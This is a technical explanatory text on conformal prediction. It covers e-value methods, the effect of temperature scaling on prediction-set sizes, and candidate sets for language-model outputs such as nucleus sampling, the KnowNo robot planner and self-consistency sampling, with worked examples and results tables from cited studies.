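An analyst who looks at several values of K and reports the smallest that seems good enough is selecting on noise again. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a general procedure that accounts for this, called fixed-sequence testing. The analyst starts with the largest K, checks whether the 95% lower limit on its inclusion probability is above the target, and moves to the next smaller K only if it is. Suppose 1,000 examples give 965 hits for K = 5, 952 for K = 4, 930 for K = 3 and 880 for K = 2. With a 90% target, the procedure accepts K = 5, 4 and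 3, then stops at K = 2. The chance that it accepts any K whose true inclusion probability is below 90% is at most 5%, however many values the analyst tries.

Counting works equally well if K varies from input to input, provided the analyst fixed the rule for choosing K before looking at the calibration data. It fails when the rule depends on those data, because the same examples are then used both to set the rule and to test it. For example, in one experiment, Gauthier and coauthors let K range from one to three, depending on how mixed the labels were among the 20 nearest calibration images.

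### Choosing the rate after seeing the data

Standard conformal prediction requires the user to choose the coverage level before seeing the sets. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who gets seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage and would rather have three at 98%. The 98% guarantee applies only if the doctor always uses 98%. If the doctor switches to 98% whenever the list looks too long, the switch might happen for the very patients whose true diagnosis is among the ones dropped.

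A different statistical tool, the e-value, makes such choices legitimate. An e-value is the observed value of a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1. For conformal prediction, Gauthier and coauthors divide a label's nonconformity score by the average score, with the new example included:

$$E_y = \frac{s(x,y)}{\frac{1}{n+1}\bigl(s_1 + \dots + s_n + s(x,y)\bigr)}$$

Here s₁ to s_n are the true-label scores of the calibration examples, and E_y is the ratio of label y's score to the average of that score and the n calibration scores. For the true label of the new input, this ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, because the n + 1 ratios always add up to n + 1 and exchangeability gives each the same expected value. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The set of all labels with E_y below 1/α therefore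 contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

To get a set of K labels, the analyst lowers α until one more label would enter. This level, α̃, is 1 divided by the ratio of the first label left out. In the five-label example, if the nonconformity score is minus the logarithm of the softmax score and a large calibration sample has an average score of 0.30, the first label left out for K = 2 is C. Its score is 2.53 and its ratio is 2.53/0.30 ≈ 8.4, so α̃ is 0.12. For K = 3, the first label left out is D, and α̃ is 0.09.

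The level now depends on the data, and ordinary conformal prediction would offer no guarantee. With e-values a guarantee survives, by a short argument. If the set misses the answer, the true label's ratio must be at least 1/α̃. The quantity that equals 1/α̃ for a miss and 0 for a hit is therefore never larger than the true label's ratio, so its average is at most 1:

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[\,Y \notin C(X)\,]}{\tilde{\alpha}}\right] \le 1$$

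An earlier paper, *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier et al., 2025), states this result. If α̃ barely changes from one input to the next, the result implies that the overall miss rate is at most about the average of α̃. The analyst estimates this average by treating each calibration example in turn as the new input and computing its α̃ from the others.

The approximate guarantee can fail when α̃ varies widely between inputs. Suppose α̃ is 0.01 for half of all inputs and 0.19 for the other half, so that its average is 0.10. The exact inequality would still allow no misses in the first half and a miss rate of 38% in the second, for an overall rate of 19%. Gauthier and coauthors also derive a guarantee that doesn't need the approximation. They tested the approximate guarantee on a CIFAR-10 network with 91.1% accuracy, using set sizes from one to three and calibration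 samples of 100, 1,000 and 5,000. Actual coverage was above the average stated coverage in every combination, but each was measured on only 200 test images, so a small violation would have been hard to see.

In another example, they trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant breast tumours and applied ordinary conformal prediction with a 98% coverage target. In 200 trials it returned both labels 33 times and no label once, and neither result helps a doctor decide which kind of tumour it is. With K set to 1, the backward method returns at most one label and gives a coverage level that the doctor can accept or reject.

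The stated level tends to be lower than the actual coverage, because Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of scores. In *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation*, Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) measured an average gap of 4.2 percentage points across three image datasets. The gap was 5.4 points for a CIFAR-10 network with K = 2, so a pair of labels that contains the answer 98% of the time would have a stated level below 93%.

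The paper's remedy is to reshape the nonconformity scores before taking the ratios. Markov's inequality is exact only for a quantity that is always either 0 or 1/α, so the best transformation is a step function that gives zero to labels that fit well enough to enter the set and a positive value to the rest. The practical version approximates this step and keeps the labels in the same order. Under the paper's conditions, it changes the coverage stated for the sets but not the sets themselves. It reduced the average difference to 1.1 points and the CIFAR-10 difference to 0.7.

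For a constant K, even the improved version adds little to counting hits. With 1,000 examples and a hit rate of 98%, the lower end of the binomial interval would be about one point below the measured rate, and calculating it requires no approximation involving α̃. The e-value method is more useful when the size rule depends on the calibration data. Even then, an analyst with plenty of examples could use half to set the rule and count hits on the other half.

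E-values can also let the reader choose K. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) assigns each label the level at which it drops out of the set, 1/E_y. In the five-label example, this is 0.84 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.09 for D and E. The reader can look at these levels before deciding where to cut the list, and the inequality for data-dependent levels still applies. The levels are not label probabilities. They add up to 1.30 here, and 0.12 is not the chance that the answer lies outside A and B for this particular input.

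In *Adaptive Coverage Policies*, Gauthier and coauthors train a small network to choose α̃ for each input. The training objective is the size of the set plus a multiple of α̃, and the analyst adjusts that multiple until the sets have the desired average size. A hard input can then get a larger set, a lower stated coverage, or both. For any coverage rate fixed in advance, e-value sets are generally slightly larger than ordinary conformal sets, so a user who will never change the target coverage has no reason to use them.

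## Why better-calibrated scores can give larger conformal sets

Many analysts recalibrate the softmax scores before applying conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for instance, temperature-scaled every network in their ImageNet experiment. Temperature scaling improves the probabilities, but it usually makes an overconfident network's sets larger under APS and RAPS, which compare running totals of the scores with a threshold.

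Recalibration doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, and dividing the logits by a fixed T just produces another one. The conformal step then computes a threshold for that score. As with the λ in RAPS, the analyst has to fit T on different examples from the ones used to set the threshold. The choice of T can then change only the size of the sets and how evenly they cover different kinds of input. With the rank score it changes neither, because the labels keep their order.

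### Set sizes before and after

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, measured the effect on six networks. They split the evaluation images at random 100 times, each time using 10% to fit T, another 10% to set the threshold and the rest for testing. These are the average numbers of labels per set at a 90% target, before and after temperature scaling:

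| Dataset and network | T | Threshold score | APS | RAPS | Class gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.3 → 11.1 | 2.7 → 4.3 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.7 → 4.9 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.3 → 9.1 | 2.9 → 5.0 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.3 → 6.5 | 3.0 → 4.3 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
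| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

Average coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the target throughout. Sets from the threshold score hardly changed, but the APS sets grew by as much as 75%. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got a larger set and about half kept the same size, so a few enormous sets can't explain the growth. Angelopoulos and colleagues' APS sets for ResNet-152 averaged 10.4 labels after temperature scaling and would probably have been much smaller without it.

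The larger sets did reduce the class gap for all six networks. This gap is the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, over the 5% of classes where that distance is largest. Much of the gap on ImageNet is due to chance. With about 40 test images per class, the worst 50 classes would be about 11 points off even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, so a fall from 16.0 to 13.8 is a larger improvement than it looks.

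Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same growth with six calibration methods. They used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and repeated each experiment 20 times. All six methods lowered the top score's ECE, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%. At a 90% target, the average APS set grew from 4.9 labels to 6.7 with temperature scaling, 7.4 with vector scaling and about 12 with label smoothing. RAPS sets grew from 2.6 labels to between 3.6 and 10.2. Label smoothing trains a different network, so the growth it produced may not come entirely from calibration. They saw no clear relation between calibration and the sets for the threshold score.

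All six of Dabah and Tirer's networks were overconfident. Calibrating an underconfident network requires a temperature T below 1, which should shrink its APS sets. Many recent ImageNet networks are underconfident, so calibrating them may not conflict with keeping their sets small.

### Why the sets grow

Raising the temperature T lowers the sum of the top K scores for every K. The APS threshold is such a sum, taken from a calibration example, so it falls too. A set grows only if its running totals fall by more than the threshold does.

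Suppose the example that sets the threshold has scores of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and its true label ranks fourth. Without the random factor in APS, the threshold is the sum of the first four scores, 0.92. In the five-label example, the running totals for the first three labels are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.93. The third total exceeds the threshold, so the set is {A, B}. At T = 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.89 and the totals become 0.54, 0.73 and 0.85. The set now includes C because its running total fell by 0.08, while the threshold fell by only 0.03.

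Dabah and Tirer argue that this is the typical case. The examples that determine a 90% threshold tend to be hard ones with fairly flat scores, which a higher T changes little. An ordinary input has one dominant score and loses more. They prove that a small step from a hard example's scores towards more decisive ones increases this loss, provided T is large enough. However, T must exceed 1 divided by the hard example's top score by some margin. With a top score of 0.35, that means a T above 2.9, while the calibration temperatures in their experiments were between 1.0 and 1.8. The theorem therefore makes their explanation plausible but doesn't cover the cases they measured.

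Xi and colleagues instead bound the average set size. Let ε_j be the amount by which label j's APS score rises when T is lowered from some starting value. With constants c and γ between 0 and 1,

$$E\,|C(X)| \;\le\; m - \sum_{j=1}^{m} c\,(2\varepsilon_j)^{\gamma}$$

A lower T makes every ε_j larger, which lowers this upper bound, but that doesn't prove the sets get smaller. With 1,000 labels, average set sizes of 5 and 20 could both be far below the bound. Both theories also leave out the random factor that the experiments included, so the measurements are better evidence than the proofs.

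### Choosing a temperature for the sets

An analyst can choose T for its effect on the conformal sets. Dabah and Tirer tried values from 0.3 to 2. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a higher T generally gave larger APS and RAPS sets and more even coverage across classes. Xi and colleagues tried values from 0.4 to 1.3 on ImageNet. For the image network VGG16, the average APS set shrank from 20 labels at T = 1.3 to 5 at T = 0.5.

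Lowering T further eventually makes the sets grow again. Xi and colleagues found this with a ResNet-18 at temperatures between 0.12 and 0.20, where coverage also rose above the target, and they attribute it to rounding. At these temperatures, a label's running total falls short of 1 by roughly e^(−d/T), where d is how far the label's logit is below the top logit. For d = 2.5 and T = 0.12 this is about one billionth, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the total to exactly 1. Many labels then tie, so the threshold can't separate them.

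Dabah and Tirer recommend using one temperature to calibrate the probability that the user sees and a second only for the conformal calculation. To choose the second, the analyst estimates set size and class gap at a range of temperatures, using the data already reserved for fitting the first, and picks a compromise between the two.

Xi and colleagues choose the temperature automatically. Their reasoning is that the ideal set for an example stops at the true label, so the threshold should lie close to the true label's score. Their method, ConfTS, minimises the average of

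$$\bigl(q(T) - s_T(x, y)\bigr)^2$$

where q(T) is the conformal threshold at temperature T and s_T(x, y) is the true label's APS score without the random factor. They do this on data kept apart from the examples that set the final threshold. On ImageNet at a 90% target, all six networks got a temperature below 0.8. The average APS set shrank from 9.1 labels to 4.8 for a ResNet-50 and from 14.6 to 2.3 for ViT-B/16.

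The two studies agree on how calibration affects APS and RAPS, but their goals for the sets differ. Xi and colleagues aim for small sets and concede that their method may not help conditional coverage. Dabah and Tirer's results suggest that Xi and colleagues' method would make coverage less even. The threshold score is a simpler option for someone who only wants small sets, since it gave ResNet-152 sets of 1.95 labels without tuning. However, its class gap was 23 points, compared with 16 for APS.

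### Accurate sums and large sets

Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, so errors in the lower-ranked scores might still be inflating the sets. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with TabPFN, whose top-K sums had the lowest calibration error of four methods at every K from 1 to 5. They built APS sets for the same tasks, with ten labels and a 90% target:

| Method | ECE of top-five sum | Average set size | Coverage |
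|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.5 points | 5.46 | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression | 1.3 points | 5.96 | 99.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.9 points | 5.32 | 99.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8 points | 1.80 | 94.9% |

TabPFN's sets were three times as large as those of nearest neighbours, the method with the worst top-five sums. Only logistic regression had larger sets. In a wider comparison, TabDPT tied for the lowest top-1 error and had the largest sets, with 6.06 labels.

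These sets come from a version of APS without the random factor, so they always include the label that takes the running total past the threshold. The threshold is close to 1 because a confident, correct prediction has a running total of 0.99 or more after its first label.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can have the same problem. Suppose its top score is 0.998 for 80% of inputs. For the other 20%, its ten scores are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.001. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.998, which the first group reaches with one label and the second with nine. The sets contain 2.6 labels on average and include the true label 99.8% of the time. With the random factor, the threshold drops to 0.90 and the average to 1.3 labels.

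Zhang and colleagues found the same thing when they added the random factor. TabPFN's coverage fell to 91.4% and its average set shrank from 5.51 labels to 1.39, level with logistic regression and smaller than the 1.50 for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours had looked efficient because it often gives one label a score of exactly 1, so that label alone reaches any threshold, whether or not it is right. The original set sizes mostly reflected how each method's scores behave close to 1, so they are weak evidence about calibration.

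### A sparse softmax with a conformal temperature

*Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem and colleagues, 2025) connects temperature scaling to conformal prediction by replacing the softmax. The simplest replacement, sparsemax, divides the logits by the temperature T, subtracts a constant τ from each and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the remaining numbers sum to 1. Softmax never gives a label a score of exactly zero, but sparsemax often does. The labels with nonzero scores form a candidate set, which grows as T increases.

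With the logits sorted from highest to lowest, the label at rank r gets a nonzero score exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r-1} \bigl(z_{(k)} - z_{(r)}\bigr) < T$$

If the label's score is nonzero, its scaled logit is above τ. After the sum is divided by T, replacing that logit with τ makes every term larger and turns the terms into the scores of the labels ranked above it. Those scores total less than 1, so the original sum is less than T. If the label's score is zero, its scaled logit is at most τ, and the same replacement shows that the sum is at least T.

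The left side can therefore serve as a nonconformity score, and its conformal threshold is the temperature. In the five-label example, the sums for A to E are 0, 1.54, 2.80, 4.87 and 6.03. If the threshold computed from calibration data is 3, then T = 3, and sparsemax assigns scores of 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02 to A, B and C, and zero to D and E.

Those three scores add up to 1, but at a 90% target, sets built this way contain the answer only 90% of the time. The sets have guaranteed average coverage, but the sum of their sparsemax scores always overstates it by 10 percentage points. Anyone who shows these sets to a user should state the coverage rate instead of the sum.

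Campos and colleagues tested sparsemax and related functions on three image datasets and one dataset of news texts. A version tuned for small sets did about as well as the threshold score, while plain sparsemax usually gave larger sets, especially at strict targets. For softmax, which is at one end of this family, the nonconformity score is the distance d from the top logit. Ignoring rounding, APS approaches this rule as T falls towards zero.

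They also measured how often ImageNet sets of different sizes contained the answer, again at a 90% target:

| Labels in the set | Threshold score | RAPS | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 2 or 3 | 85.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 80.8% | 77.4% | 61.8% |

RAPS sets with seven to ten labels contained the answer only 61.6% of the time.

### Making the scores sum to the target

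Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, use conformal sets to correct the probabilities. For each input, they build the conformal set, then search for a temperature T at which the scores in the set sum to the target. In the five-label example, if the set is {A, B} and the target is 0.90, a T of 0.83 raises the sum from 0.85 to 0.90, with 0.78 for A and 0.12 for B. If the set instead holds one label with a score of 0.96, a T above 1 lowers that score to 0.90.

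A mass-threshold rule with a 90% target then selects exactly the conformal set, so it has the same coverage guarantee. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, these sets missed a 90% target by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 after ordinary temperature scaling and 6.1 with no correction. However, the analyst already had these sets before changing any scores. The method adds a probability of 0.90 to each set, and conformal prediction guarantees that figure only on average.

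A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated in the same way. In the ImageNet results for RAPS, a claim of 0.90 coverage would be about 5 points too low for sets with at most one label and 28 points too high for sets with seven to ten.

Kazantsev and colleagues show that the step would be justified if the sets had exactly the stated coverage for each input, at every level, because the true probabilities could then be calculated from the differences in coverage between sets. For example, if {A} covered 70% for a given input and {A, B} covered 85%, B's probability would have to be 15%. But they note that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without further assumptions about the data.

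How much damage the assumption does depends on the target. A ResNet-56 classified 94.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. These are its results for the version with one threshold for all images and a nonconformity score based on single softmax values:

| Correction | ECE of top score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.254 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.01 | 0.193 |
| Sum of 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.200 |
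| Sum of 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.282 |
| Sum of 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.270 |
| Sum of 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.388 |

On such an easy dataset, most sets should hold a single label, so their top score equals the target. A score of 0.80 is far too low for a network that is right 94% of the time. At 0.95 the ECE vanishes, probably because the target is close to the network's accuracy. The log loss also depends on how well the network separates easy images from hard ones, and it was worse for the 0.95 version than with no correction.

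The method looks better with many labels. On iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species, one version had the best results on all the main calibration measures. On ImageNet it improved the paper's own measure, which averages the error for each image over all m nested sets, from one label to the full list. That measure is easy to do well on, since with 1,000 labels most of these sets hold nearly all the score and almost always contain the answer.

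In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers deliberately distorted the probabilities by dividing the classes into three groups and applying random temperatures that made one group's scores too flat and another's too sharp. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the distorted scores had an ECE of 28.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling left it at 29.1%, as one would expect when scores are wrong in both directions, while the best conformal version reduced it to 3.7%. The latest version of the paper describes ordinary pretrained networks without this distortion, and the conformal method loses its advantage in ECE. For the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a single temperature cut the ECE from 14% to less than 0.5%, while the conformal version in the table left it between 4% and 6%, depending on the target.

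## Candidate sets from language models

A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens, the words and word pieces from which it builds text. At each point in a text, a softmax over the vocabulary, which often holds 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, scores every possible next token. Most users want a whole answer, though, so developers build candidate sets in three different ways:

| Candidates | What the program adds up | What counts as the true answer | Can it be missing from every candidate? |
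|---|---|---|---|
| Likely next tokens | Softmax scores of tokens | The token that actually comes next in a text | No, because the vocabulary can spell any text |
| Fixed answer options | Softmax scores of the option letters | The correct option | Yes, unless the list is certain to include it |
| Whole answers | How often each answer comes up in repeated runs, or probabilities that the model states | Any answer that a checker accepts | Yes |

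### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose a model writes four possible answers to each question, and a softmax over those four gives them 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The list L contains the correct answer for 80% of questions, and on those questions the scores are perfectly calibrated. The inclusion probability of the top K is then

$$P(Y \in C_K) = P(Y \in L) \times P(Y \in C_K \mid Y \in L)$$

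| K | Claimed inclusion probability | Actual inclusion probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The gap grows with K, whereas the overstatement from oversized logits disappears once the set includes every label. Temperature scaling can't close the gap for the full list of four candidates, because their scores add up to 1 at any temperature.

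Adding a fifth option, "none of these", can close this gap. If that option scores 0.20 and the other scores shrink in proportion, the top two answers score 0.48 and 0.20, which gives the correct total of 0.68. But the score for "none of these" comes from the same softmax and can be as wrong as the others. Fitting a separate calibration curve to the top-K sums for each K also works, because a question with no correct candidate counts as a miss.

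### Next tokens

Many programs generate text by top-p (nucleus) sampling, which draws each token from a mass-threshold set with target p. With p = 0.9, the set should contain the actual next token of a human-written text at least 90% of the time.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested this with Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia and checked the set at each of 245,923 positions. With p = 0.9, the sets contained the true next token less than 90% of the time. The conformal threshold was higher than the target rate at every target they tried, and the gap was slightly larger for larger models.

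Ravfogel and colleagues also sorted the positions into ten groups by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its scores. Overconfidence was worst where entropy was lowest, when a few tokens had nearly all the score. It was especially strong when the actual token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", because the models favoured a few such words where human writers varied more. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, which violates the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes, but the thresholds were similar when the researchers used only one token per sentence.

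*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) tested a successor to this method on machine translation. At each step, the model received the reference translation so far, and coverage was the share of steps at which the candidate set contained the next reference token. In one comparison, plain top-p sets appear to have reached about 83% coverage in one setting and 80% in another. The conformal version, designed for data that are not exchangeable, fell short of its 90% target by up to 8 points. Adjusting its temperature parameter could raise coverage further only by making the sets very large.

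The long tail of unlikely labels is a bigger problem with large vocabularies than it was on ImageNet. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) applied APS to Gemma-2B, a Google model with a 256,000-token vocabulary, to predict the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. For a 90% target, the conformal threshold on the summed softmax scores was 0.985. The sets averaged 847 tokens and contained the true token 91.2% of the time, so their summed scores overstated coverage by about 7 percentage points.

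Kotla and Kotla report cutting the average set to 4.3 tokens by removing tokens that almost never occur and dividing the logits by T = 0.1. This part of the study is less convincing because the reported coverage drops to 72% at T = 0.05, which should not happen if the conformal threshold is recomputed for that temperature.

Counting only the writer's token as correct is also a strict test, because a set that misses it may still contain a good continuation. After "The capital of France is", the method kept the tokens for "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", and a correct sentence could continue with any of them.

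The coverage rate for each token also does not carry over to the whole answer. If each set covers the next token 90% of the time and misses are independent, the sets cover a full 20-token answer only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. *CoVeR* (2025) addresses this limitation of step-by-step methods.

### Answer options

In a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is a single letter, so the softmax scores of the letters can serve as scores for the options. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. It works in four steps:

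1. PaLM-2L, a Google language model, reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions.
2. A program adds the option "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five.
3. The model chooses a letter, and the program records the softmax scores of all five letters.
4. The program keeps every option whose score passes a conformal threshold, computed from 400 labelled scenes. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

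Scoring the letters instead of the written actions avoids a strong dependence on length, because the probability of a sentence is a product over its tokens. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", conformal sets based on sentence probabilities held 4.06 options on average, compared with 2.17 for sets based on letter probabilities.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with mass-threshold sets built from the same letter scores. In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls, and exactly one option was correct. The target was 85%, with 200 trials for each type of ambiguity. The mass-threshold sets did not reach the target consistently, and they deviated further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous.

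On real robots, they lowered the mass-threshold target until both methods chose correct plans equally often in simulation, then compared how much help each needed:

| Task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Options per set | Steps needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | Conformal | 75% | 76% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting food, several steps | Mass threshold | 58% | 76% | 2.04 | 72% |
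| Kitchen, one step | Conformal | 85% | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, one step | Mass threshold | 76% | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |

With a 75% target, the mass-threshold version would have asked for help at 87% of the sorting steps. The mass-threshold sets were too cautious here, but this doesn't prove that the softmax scores were too low. With only five options, the rule can overshoot its target by a lot. For example, if two options score 0.50 each, a target of 0.58 gives a set that includes both, for a total of 1. Also, in both tasks, a step could have several acceptable actions, and a set needed to contain only one of them.

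KnowNo avoids the loss of coverage over several steps by calibrating whole plans. It scores each plan by the lowest score that the correct option receives at any step. If this score passes the threshold, the correct option passes at every step, so a single threshold gives the target rate for the whole plan.

The guarantee counts "an option not listed here" as a correct answer when all four written actions are wrong. If the set contains that option, a person supplies the missing action. This is reasonable for a robot with a helper, but for a user who needs the actual answer, the set will contain it less often than the stated rate.

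Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. With GPT-3.5's scores, KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but its sets averaged 2.50 options and it asked for help in 86% of cases.

### Ranking repeated answers

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token scores. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the frequency of each answer instead. Mouzouni samples ten answers to each question, merges equivalent ones and ranks them by how often they occur. The nonconformity score of a calibration question is the rank of the first correct answer in this ranking, so the conformal threshold is the number of answers to show.

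These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a 90% target. The last column gives the share of questions for which none of 20 runs produced a correct answer:

| Benchmark | Test questions | Average set size | Coverage | No correct answer in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 409 | 1.00 | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 500 | 1.00 | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU, four-option exam questions | 500 | 1.11 | 83.8% | 15.2% |
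| BigBench, choosing a film | 125 | 1.10 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 82 | 1.32 | 70.7% | 26.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, coverage exceeds the target because the most common answer alone is correct more often than the target requires. On the other three, coverage falls short, almost entirely because none of the 20 runs produced the correct answer for some questions. Among questions where at least one run was correct, coverage is 96.7% or higher on every benchmark.

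A true answer that is missing from the samples has an infinite rank. If this happens on more than 10% of calibration questions, the threshold for a 90% target is also infinite, and no finite list of sampled answers can reach that threshold. The experiment stopped at two answers on these three benchmarks, and Mouzouni acknowledges that the 90% guarantee does not apply there.

Adding up the frequencies would hide the problem, because they always total 1 across all sampled answers. A program that kept every answer from 20 runs would assign the set an inclusion probability of 1.00, but the set would contain the true answer only 73% of the time on HumanEval, 79% on BigBench and 85% on MMLU. More runs make the frequencies steadier but don't make the answers much better. Going from one run to 20 lowered the error rate of the most common answer from 6.4% to 4.6% on GSM8K, but only from 21.2% to 20.0%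 on MMLU.

This is easy to fix for multiple-choice questions, because the program has the full list of options and can rank those the model never produced below the others. The ranking then always includes the correct option, so a conformal threshold can reach 90% coverage with larger sets. This doesn't work for open questions, where nobody can list the answers that the model failed to produce.

There is reason to be cautious about some of these results. Two other tables in the paper give coverage of about 98% for GPT-4.1 on MMLU at the same target, with no explanation for the difference. On HumanEval and TruthfulQA, the method sorted all answers into two classes, correct and incorrect, using program tests or a second model. A set containing both classes does not help a user choose between two programs. These two benchmarks therefore measure whether the model can produce a correct answer,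 but not how useful a list of its answers would be.

Mouzouni also suggests finding the highest target that the most common answer can meet on its own. This "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions on which that answer is correct, divided by n + 1, so it is almost the same as the hit rate for K = 1. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU. Reporting this level avoids promising a rate that the model cannot reach.

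### Answers listed with probabilities

A model can also write several answers in one response and state a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, to give three answers this way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's responses and training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

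In one version, the reward was the number of correct answers on the list. The other version subtracted a penalty for wrong probabilities. With answers a₁ to a_K and stated probabilities q₁ to q_K, its reward was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}]\bigr)^2$$

For a given list, the penalty is smallest on average when each stated probability equals the chance that its answer is correct.

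To measure the result, Puri and colleagues define Set ECE, the expected calibration error of the whole list. A list counts as a hit if at least one answer is correct. Its claimed probability depends on whether a question can have several correct answers:

$$
q_{\text{set}} =
\begin{cases}
q_1 + \dots + q_K & \text{if only one answer can be correct} \\
1 - (1-q_1)\cdots(1-q_K) & \text{if several can be correct}
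\end{cases}
$$

In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. These sum to 1.00, but the medical dataset accepts several diagnoses for the same patient, so the second formula applies and gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71. This formula treats the three diagnoses as independent, which is doubtful for related diseases.

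| Dataset | Set ECE, reward for correct answers only | Set ECE, with probability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, medical diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| MBPP, programming | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| HotPotQA with missing information | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the error on medical diagnosis but barely helped on HotPotQA. Each HotPotQA question has one correct answer, and the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. The model's three answers included the correct one only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues traced the error to the model's strong tendency to make its probabilities add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be correct.

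The model can't have done this every time, because the Set ECE would have been 0.73 if all the sums had been 1. If the model overstated throughout, the actual error of 0.44 implies an average sum of about 0.71, which is still far too high.

The penalty gives the model only a weak incentive to avoid such sums. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being correct, stating 0.33 instead of 0.09 for each lowers the expected reward by about 0.06, whereas one more correct answer adds 1. Puri and colleagues also suggest that the model rarely produced lower totals during training, so it had little chance to learn that they would lead to a higher reward.

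### What post-training does to the scores

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, using the log loss. They then usually post-train it, often with instruction tuning on examples of good responses followed by reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a theoretical reason to expect calibration after pretraining. If a pretrained model can predict from a question alone how likely it is to give each possible answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one, its confidence in those answers should be calibrated on questions like its training data. OPT's overconfident top-p sets concern single tokens, so they don't refute this.

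The same theory applies to instruction tuning with the log loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. Many common rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct or people prefer it, so keeping the model's probabilities accurate doesn't increase the reward.

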